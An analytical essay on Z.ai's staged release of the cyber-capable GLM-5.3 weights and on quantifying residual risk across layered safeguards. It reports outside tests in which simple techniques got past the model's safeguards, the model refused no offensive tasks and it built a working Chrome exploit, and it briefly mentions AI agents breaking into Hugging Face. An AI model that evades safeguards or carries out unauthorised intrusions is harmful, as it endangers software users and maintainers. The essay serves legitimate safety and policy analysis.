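Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known software flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, up from 24.4. These scores put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of the best closed US models on CyberGym and well behind them on ExploitBench.

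The improvement was only partly a surprise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws during training but had not set out to improve its ability to exploit them to the same degree.

Reports differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. But DeepLearning.AI's article lists a paid API and subscriptions from $18 a month. Both fit eWeek's account, in which vetted partners had the sensitive exploit features and ordinary customers had a version with safeguards meant to reject malicious requests. So Z.ai withheld the weights and some functions, but paying customers could already use the rest of the model.

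Z.ai had also built a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which had been running anonymously on public platforms as Ox Alpha. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published Flash's weights under a permissive licence while the larger model's were still unreleased. Outside tests later showed that Flash could also do serious offensive cybersecurity work. Holding back one model's weights achieves less if people can already download a capable related model.

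### What Z.ai's ledger recorded

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that it said its GLM models had helped to find. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects as of 18 August. Of these, 53 were public and 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the people who knew the details had agreed to keep them private while maintainers worked on repairs. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the findings critical or high in severity.

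These figures match the total that Z.ai announced, but the total does not show what GLM-5.3 could find by itself. The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the firm NSFOCUS together submitted another 742. noze concludes that the numbers reflect a coordinated disclosure programme rather than a model. Axios attributes the findings to Z.ai's GLM models in general. If GLM-5.2 found some of them, anyone could have been using a downloaded copy to look for the same flaws since June.

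About 98% of the findings were still under embargo ten days before the weights were due. An embargoed flaw may already have an unannounced fix, so the ledger's split between disclosed and embargoed findings does not show how many flaws maintainers had fixed. It also does not show how many users had installed the fixes, or how many findings would have proved harmless on closer inspection. Without those numbers, nobody can work out how much safer the listed software was on 28 August than on 14 August.

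Findings also take a long time to check. noze cites a campaign from the CyberGym paper in which AI agents looking for new flaws produced 759 crashes. People sorted through them and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. A better model may produce fewer false leads, but it also produces more reports, and the same maintainers have to read them. Z.ai's ledger held an average of nine findings per project.

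### What outsiders found after publication

Z.ai put the GLM-5.3 weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, as planned. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Z.ai said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber capability. The model card gives capability scores but no results from that evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai learned or whether it changed the model in response.

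GLM-5.2 was released under the permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.3 has a new licence, which requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. This requirement covers only a few very large companies and does not prevent criminals who have a copy of the files from misusing the model.

Hardware was a more practical obstacle, though not a lasting one. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, far more than a normal computer has. But noze notes that one program already ran GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, in about 25 gigabytes by reading most of the weights from disk. The program was slow, which may not deter an attacker.

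The first major outside assessment came on 17 September from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

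Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device software.

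Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, which is a reason to seek confirmation elsewhere. The security firm Irregular provided some in October. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

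Irregular also found that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successes in the flaw-finding runs it examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Some apparent discoveries may therefore have been recollections, so some scores may overstate the model's ability to find flaws. This matters less for Anthropic's finding of previously unknown flaws, which the model could not simply have remembered.

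If Z.ai meant to use the two weeks to harden the model's refusals, later tests suggest it made little progress. They don't rule out some improvement, because nobody outside Z.ai tested the same model before and after the hold. The weakness was also not new. In July, five weeks before Z.ai announced the new model, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits. Even successful hardening would mainly have stopped users who made no effort to remove it.

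The outside tests also came too late to affect the release. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2, and its report on GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after the weights. If other evaluators work at a similar pace, a two-week hold is too short for them to test a model, report a problem and leave the developer time to act on it. Giving evaluators the model before it is announced would help more than asking them to work faster.

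### Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, an access tier that did not end in a weight release. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious users had similarly capable models.

A tier like this can last much longer than a hold before publication because the developer keeps the weights and has not promised a date. But Anthropic could not control how long its head start would last. It ended when another developer published a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues identify that model as GLM-5.3, which was published less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

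The figures on repair are more telling. On a separate public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws it has found in open-source software with its Claude models and reported to maintainers after human review. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic, and some of the reports were probably recent. Even so, more than six months after Mythos Preview appeared, most of the flaws reported by a well-resourced company that checked its findings first were apparently still unrepaired. Two weeks was therefore probably too short for maintainers to fix most of the flaws in Z.ai's ledger.

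### How long a hold would need to be

A holding period postpones harm by making attackers start later. It prevents harm only if something useful happens in the meantime. For example, defenders might repair flaws that the model could have found, or the developer might discover something that changes the release.

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of a holding period matters. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws, defenders learn of all of them on the day the hold starts, and each day they repair 1% of those remaining. After 14 days they have repaired 131, and attackers who download the model can still use the other 869. After 120 days they have repaired 701, which leaves 299. If only a tenth of the maintainers hear about their flaws during the hold, only about 13 flaws would be repaired in 14 days.

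Real repair times vary widely. The Australian security firm Tanto Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it. Some open-source communities work faster. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026), a message to a mailing list for open-source security, gives 14 days as the longest embargo that the lists there accept. Z.ai's hold is the same length, but the embargo only limits how long a flaw is kept secret, and the repair may take longer.

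Developers of closed models give defenders much more time than Z.ai's hold did, though not necessarily on purpose. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

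| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's hold on the GLM-5.3 weights | 14 days |
| Longest embargo on the mailing lists, according to Dahlman | 14 days |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, counted from its release | 22 days |
| Repair and installation under Tanto Security's policy | 120 days |
| Lag of open models on cyber tasks, according to AISI | 4 to 7 months |

Z.ai's hold added roughly a tenth to the shortest lag in the table and a smaller fraction to the longest. On these figures, what defenders do in the months after a closed model first shows a new capability matters much more than whether an open-weight developer then waits another two weeks.

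Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a broader version of this argument in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, trying to stop anyone from getting it would require ever more intrusive controls. She would rather treat its spread as likely and use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

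Her argument fits the cases well. Brown's students reproduced GPT-2, and Z.ai caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one test of exploitation. Its weak point is that a buffer helps only people who know it has started and can act. A hospital that cannot use the closed model and has nobody to install updates gains little from a seven-month lag. The buffer also seems to be shrinking, though AISI tested only two open models for its 2026 estimate and warned that it could not predict how soon others would match the latest closed ones.

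People also disagree about secrecy. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the same mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that people should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public. Several groups had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo, and an attacker who found it with a similar model would have told nobody. He therefore wants maintainers to refuse embargoes for such flaws and fix them quickly in the open.

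If he is right, Z.ai's 2,383 embargoed findings were less secret than they looked, since paying customers could use much of the model during the hold. But quick disclosure has also become more dangerous. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one, and the model combined them into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost about $20. Publishing a fix may now allow attackers to build a working attack within a day, while many users take weeks to install the fix. Faster installation would help under either policy, but a holding period does little to speed it up unless the developer tells people which software to update.

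### Objections to tiers and holds

Critics can reasonably suspect that a two-week hold is mostly publicity. Z.ai announced its delay alongside impressive cyber scores and a list of thousands of flaws, and delaying a model because it seems dangerous also makes it sound powerful. The company also promised to release the weights after two weeks, before it had finished the evaluation planned for that period. A fixed date gives defenders a deadline, but it makes it look as if the test results could not change the decision to release.

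In Z.ai's favour, it set up a partner programme, reported flaws to maintainers and openly acknowledged that it could not control the model after publication. It also made it easier to ask other Chinese developers why they don't do the same. The suspicion would be easier to dismiss if Z.ai had said in advance what result would have stopped the release, or had published the results afterwards.

Another objection to holding periods is that rivals will release an equivalent model anyway. That happened with GPT-2, and after August 2019 the remaining delay gave OpenAI little except time to finish its studies. The objection is weaker when the held model is clearly ahead of the open alternatives. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2, so during the two-week hold an attacker who wanted to run the better model on private hardware had nothing equivalent to download.

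The same comparison can change quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the US and UK institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so in 20 tasks on average. DeepLearning.AI took this as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, published in September, make that much harder to believe.

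Vetting may also keep out people who would have done useful work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading US models, but their guardrails blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program would have even less chance of convincing a vetting team than Hugging Face, a well-known company with an urgent and legitimate need.

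A developer can reduce this drawback without giving everyone the model. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for maintainers who asked, so they could get the findings without the model itself. But Z.ai would then have a list of vulnerabilities in other people's software, and some maintainers may not want a company in another country to have one. Those maintainers benefit from published weights because they can run the model privately. This can also be cheaper than using a closed model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the closed models it compared.

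*Staged release* argues that staging seems superfluous if a developer tests a model well, leaves a margin for error and monitors its use, especially when each model is only slightly better than the last. The post concedes that no laboratory appeared to be doing all of this very well, and that staging becomes more important when the other safeguards are weak. For open weights, this concession matters more than the objection, because monitoring ends at publication and any mistake in testing becomes permanent. A stage meant to catch such mistakes needs information that the tests did not supply, such as reports from partners who used the model for their own purposes.

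### Why the cases cannot measure prevented harm

Measuring how much harm a hold prevented requires knowing what would have happened without it. For Z.ai's weights, that would mean comparing the effects of publishing on 14 August 2026 with those of waiting until 28 August, but only one of these outcomes can be observed. OpenAI's report of no strong evidence of misuse in 2019 has the same problem. The staged release may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and OpenAI would probably have made the same observation in either case.

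Comparing releases that had a holding period with releases that did not would also be misleading. Developers are more likely to delay the models that worry them most, so delayed models could cause more harm than others even if every delay helped. The risks also differ. OpenAI was worried about fake text in 2019, while Z.ai was worried about cyberattacks in 2026. Attackers seldom say which model they used, so the harm from any single release is hard to count.

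With better records, researchers could answer a narrower question, which is whether a hold led defenders to repair more software. Z.ai could publish when it reported each flaw, when the flaw was fixed and, where possible, how quickly users installed the fix. Researchers could then compare projects whose maintainers were told early with similar projects whose maintainers were told late, and count how many flaws other people rediscovered in between. The comparison would need care, because maintainers who respond quickly may also be the ones told first. Researchers would still not know how many of the repaired flaws anyone would have attacked.

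## How residual risk is calculated across successive safeguards

A developer has to decide whether to release a model's weights before anyone can measure the harm the release would cause. It can still estimate the residual risk from the probability that the model is dangerous and the probability that each safeguard fails. Engineers do the same for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where the worst accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from past records.

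### Event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, called the initiating event, and splits in two at each safeguard, with one branch for the safeguard working and one for it failing. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. Reliability Education's *Event Tree Analysis* recommends the method especially for accidents with several safeguards against them. A University of Idaho textbook advises analysts to set the boundaries of the system, then identify what could go wrong and which countermeasures apply, before drawing the tree.

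The following tree for an open-weight release uses invented numbers. A new model has a dangerous capability with probability 0.2. If it does, tests miss the capability with probability 0.1. If tests miss it, monitored access during the holding period also misses it with probability 0.2. If both miss it, the weight-level safeguard fails after publication with probability 0.5.

| Outcome | Probability | Out of 1,000 models |
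|---|---|---|
| The model has no dangerous capability | 0.8 | 800 |
| Tests find the capability | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 180 |
| Tests miss it, but monitored access reveals it | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 16 |
| Both miss it, but the weight-level safeguard holds | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002 | 2 |
| All three safeguards fail | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002 | 2 |

If the model is dangerous, all three safeguards fail with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.01. The model has a one in five chance of being dangerous, so the overall risk is 0.002, or 1 in 500. This is the probability that a dangerous model becomes public with no working safeguard. It does not account for whether somebody then uses the model to cause harm.

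### The general rule and the special case

Call the three failures A (tests miss the capability), B (monitored access misses it) and C (the weight-level safeguard fails). For a dangerous model, the probability that all three happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Whatever the safeguards are, each failure probability after the first must apply to cases where the earlier safeguards have already failed.

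Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities gives the right answer if the failures are independent. In the example, 200 of the 1,000 models are dangerous and tests miss 20 of them. The general rule requires the developer to know how many of those 20 monitored access would also miss, but the developer can more easily estimate how many it would miss of all 200. If that figure is 40, independence implies that monitored access misses 4 of the 20, but the developer cannot confirm this from the two separate failure rates. The actual number could be higher, because the models that tests miss may be the ones whose abilities are hardest to notice by any method.

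If safeguards fail independently, halving any one failure probability halves the total risk, so the developer can choose whichever improvement is cheapest. When failures are linked, the best safeguard to improve may be the one that has least in common with the others.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified method that chemical companies developed in the 1990s. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026), by Bridges, Dowell and Massello, the first two of whom were among the method's originators, says engineers have probably carried out several million such analyses. AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013) places LOPA between purely qualitative judgement and fuller quantitative methods. LOPA aims to estimate risk only to the nearest factor of ten.

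In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst takes a single cause and a single consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by the failure probability of each protection layer. The analyst then compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator overfills a fuel tank once in ten years and the alarm fails one time in ten. A spill would then happen about once in 100 years. If the company tolerates one spill in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard that fails no more than one time in 1,000. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes using LOPA this way to set the required failure probability for an automatic safety system.

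The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. If they are not, Bridges and colleagues say that analysts cannot use LOPA and need an event tree or a fault tree. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies count a system with two sensors, two valves and one shared controller as two separate systems. This lowers the calculated risk, although a fault in the controller would disable both. Analysts using LOPA also cannot count the same work team twice in one scenario. Under that rule, a developer could not take full credit for both a team's tests and its review of user logs during the hold.

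A failure probability must also cover everything that can stop a safeguard from working. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a pressure relief valve with a second valve in the same pipe that maintenance workers can close. Several companies found that the relief valve itself failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. The chance that somebody had left the second valve shut was about 1% to 4%, even with a tag saying it should be open. The committee writing the industry's guidelines therefore told sites to assume a failure probability of 10% until they could prove that such mistakes were rare or had installed something more reliable.

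The release example has a similar gap because it treats a model as safe once testers or partners have found its dangerous capability, which is true only if the developer then withholds the weights. Testers or partners find such a capability in 196 of the 1,000 models. If the developer published one in ten of those anyway, about 20 more dangerous models would become public, and the weight-level safeguard would fail in about ten of them. The number of models with no working safeguard would rise from 2 to about 12, with no change in the quality of the tests.

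Practice often falls short of these rules. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies by operators of similar sites. Most contained some inappropriate or very uncertain data. Some broke an initiating event into components and assumed that these were independent, which may have made the event look unrealistically rare. Only one study tested how changing an input affected the result, and it varied just one input. The reviewers had only the written studies and did not inspect the sites.

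Bridges and colleagues think engineers break the independence rule only occasionally. They are more concerned about analysts copying failure probabilities from a handbook without checking them at their own plant. A relief valve in clean gas, for example, is much more reliable than one in acid. An AI developer would make the same mistake by applying the *Deep Ignorance* results to a large model.

### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

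A developer will not know any of the four inputs in the release example exactly. Suppose it can give only these ranges, which are also invented:

- The model has a dangerous capability with probability 0.1 to 0.3.
- Tests miss it with probability 0.05 to 0.3.
- Monitored access misses it with probability 0.1 to 0.4.
- The weight-level safeguard fails with probability 0.3 to 0.9.

Multiplying the lowest values gives about 1 in 6,700, and multiplying the highest gives about 1 in 31, which is 216 times as large.

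If the errors in the inputs are unrelated, the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the four values, and repeating the process thousands of times. The spread of answers shows how likely each level of risk is. If every value within a range is equally likely, the average answer in this example is about 0.005, more than twice the original 0.002, because three of the ranges extend further above their original values than below them.

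The simulation will give misleading results if it draws values separately for two safeguards that depend on the same unknown. In an invented example, two safeguards both rely on testers' skill at eliciting a model's capabilities. The developer does not know how skilled its testers are and considers two possible skill levels equally likely.

| Testers' skill | Each safeguard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
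| Good | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| Poor | 0.19 | 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0361 |
| Average of the two cases | 0.1 | 0.0181 |

Each safeguard fails 10% of the time on average, so plain multiplication gives a joint failure probability of 0.01. The correct figure is 0.0181, which is 81% higher. With three such safeguards the correct figure would be about 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 that multiplication gives.

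The two failures are independent once the developer knows how good its testers are. Until then, the first failure is evidence about the second. If the first safeguard fails, the testers are probably poor (a 95% chance), so the probability that the second safeguard also fails is 0.181. The general rule gives 0.1 × 0.181, which is again 0.0181. A simulation gives the same result if it draws the testers' skill once per run and uses it for both safeguards.

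### Repeated attempts

After the weights are published, people can attack the weight-level safeguard as often as they like. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. The 0.5 in the release example must therefore cover everyone's attempts for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

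The same formula applies to a series of releases. If each has a risk of 0.002, the chance that at least one of 50 goes wrong is about 9.5%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Attackers learn from their failures and share methods that work, so later attempts may have a better chance than early ones. Some failures, however, have a cause that persists across attempts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, in which case every attempt fails. If the model has the knowledge, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 43%, compared with the 63% the formula gives. A shared unknown therefore lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, even though it raises the chance that all the safeguards fail together.

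These probabilities also depend on who is attacking. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, assessments of AI misuse routinely omit this or describe it inconsistently. The paper proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, including money, time and prior knowledge of the subject. A safeguard that stops half of all hobbyists may stop no state laboratories, so a figure of 0.5 means little unless the attacker is described.

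### What researchers have estimated for AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed public attempt to put numbers on AI misuse. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, it calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

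To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The attacker must complete every step, so the calculation follows the same general rule as for safeguards, with each step's probability depending on success in the earlier steps. The team first used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk without useful AI. It then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench.

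No data link benchmark scores to successful crimes, so the team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. They used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, then estimate again. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

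In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. These estimates predate Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so they are not a guide to current risk.

The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between the human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk differed more, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The probability estimates agreed more closely partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a damage estimate has no upper limit.

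In the other two scenarios, the calculated risk fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts thought that 2025 tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. So part of the fall may come from how they expressed their uncertainty.

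The method handles some shared unknowns well. In each run, the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also explains how to add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. But the model leaves out some links, such as the possibility that more people might attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

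SaferAI's calculations start roughly where the release example ends, assuming that attackers already have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they left it out because determined attackers could currently get past most of them. This simplification is reasonable for an open-weight model, but it means that the results don't measure how much a particular test or holding period reduces risk.

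Other researchers have divided the problem differently. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 incidents of AI use in cyberattacks and asked experts which steps consume at least a tenth of an attacker's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. Righetti and Halstead estimated how the probability of a deliberately caused epidemic would change under hypothetical test results, such as a ten-point rise in the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Barrett and colleagues come closest to the problem of release, combining evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards on a hosted model work.

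Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, judges likelihood and severity by where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. It sets a wider safety margin for open weights.

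### Do the numbers help?

Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical estimate is easier to prove wrong than a statement that risk has risen "significantly". If a model predicts that damage will increase tenfold and annual loss figures barely change, researchers know to look for a mistake. Experts can also use numbers to find exactly where they disagree, and regulators can use them to set limits. US aviation rules, for instance, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

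Checking a forecast against annual losses is harder than this suggests. Ransom payments vary greatly from year to year, and victims often hide attacks. An unchanged total could also mean that AI helped defenders as much as attackers, which the SaferAI models do not account for. SaferAI tested its review process by sending an expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their rationales. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and noticing a false estimate is easier than producing an accurate one.

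Experts may also share a bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they can give too much weight to a recent, highly publicised failure. Averaging the estimates of people who have all read the same news will not remove that error. The paper recommends treating expert probabilities as starting beliefs and updating them as new evidence, such as test results, arrives.

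Multiplying failure probabilities makes it easy to produce a very small number from weak evidence. A developer that assigns five safeguards a failure probability of 0.1 each can report a joint failure probability of 1 in 100,000 without showing that any of them works that well. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions at this stage. They also say their method probably underestimates total risk where rare catastrophes account for much of the harm.

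These problems remain even if a developer declines to calculate the risk. A developer that publishes a model has judged the risk acceptable, and without a calculation nobody can see which assumptions it made. A presentation hosted on the website of PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, calls risk analysis imperfect but "better than nothing", and notes its important role in US nuclear regulation. NASA says the purpose of such analysis is to improve safety cost-effectively. For that purpose, a developer mainly needs to know which of two options leaves less risk, and an error that affects both equally does not change the answer.

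In the release example, the useful result is the range from 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 31. If the developer would publish even at a risk of 1 in 31, it does not need a more exact figure. If it would publish at 1 in 6,700 but not at 1 in 31, it should try to narrow the most uncertain input, which is how often tests miss a dangerous capability. Reporting only "0.2%" would hide that the decision depends on this input.

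A developer is unlikely to make enough releases to confirm the final figure. To be 95% confident that the risk per release is below 0.002, it would need about 1,500 comparable releases without a failure. Individual safeguards are easier to check. If testers caught all 29 models that researchers had secretly given a dangerous capability, the developer could be 95% confident that the testers miss fewer than 10% of such models. But even if every safeguard passed a check like this, the developer would not know how often the safeguards fail on the same model.

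## How correlated failures change the calculation

In the release example, tests miss 20 of the 200 dangerous models and monitored access would miss 40. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an estimate of 4 models missed by both, but the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

### What the separate failure rates rule out

Two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. If their failure probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the smaller of the two is therefore an upper limit on the probability that both fail. There is also a lower limit. If p₁ and p₂ add up to more than 1, the failures must overlap by at least the excess. Otherwise they may not overlap at all. In symbols,

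max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The probability that all n safeguards fail together lies within the Fréchet bounds, however their failures depend on one another. The upper bound is the smallest of the n individual failure probabilities. The lower bound is the sum of those probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

The three safeguards in the release example fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. From those figures alone, the probability that all three fail on a dangerous model could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, while multiplication gives 0.01. At the upper limit, every dangerous model that gets past the tests also gets past the other two safeguards, so those two add no protection. Since one model in five is dangerous, the overall risk could be as high as 1 in 50, rather than the 1 in 500 from multiplication.

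Adding a safeguard lowers the upper limit on the chance that all of them fail together only if the new one is more reliable than all the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, which makes nine of the safeguards useless.

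A developer can narrow the range by learning how often two of its safeguards fail together. If 6% of dangerous models get past both tests and monitored access, the probability that all three safeguards fail is at most 0.06, however often the third one fails.

### The correlation between two safeguards

Correlation measures where in this range a pair of safeguards lies. To derive the formula, give each safeguard a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. The average score is the failure probability p, and the variance, which measures how much the score varies, is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two safeguards' scores gives 1 only when both fail, so the average of that product is the probability of joint failure. Subtracting p₁p₂ from it gives the covariance. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together. Rearranging gives

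P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to filters and other defences around language models. If the correlation is zero, the identity reduces to p₁p₂, the usual product. A positive correlation makes joint failure more likely than that, and a negative one makes it less likely.

For tests and monitored access, the square root is exactly 0.12, so the probability that both fail is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. It cannot exceed 0.1, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.67. A correlation of 1 would require both safeguards to fail on exactly the same models, which is impossible when one misses 20 and the other misses 40. At the other end, a joint failure probability of zero corresponds to a correlation of about −0.17. If p₁ is the smaller failure probability, the largest possible correlation is

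√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))),

which equals 1 only when the two probabilities are the same.

This limit makes correlations easy to misread. Suppose one safeguard fails 1% of the time and another fails half the time. Their correlation cannot be higher than about 0.1, even if the weaker safeguard fails every time the stronger one does. A reader could mistake that 0.1 for near independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore caution against comparing correlations between pairs with different failure probabilities without adjusting for the limit.

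Even a small correlation between failures matters a great deal when both safeguards are reliable. The table assumes the two safeguards are equally reliable and their failures have a correlation of 0.1.

| Each safeguard fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with correlation 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 101 times |

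If each safeguard fails a tenth as often, the independent part of the formula shrinks by a factor of 100, but the correlated part shrinks only by a factor of about ten. The most impressive claims about layered safeguards, which combine several very low failure rates, therefore depend most on the safeguards failing independently.

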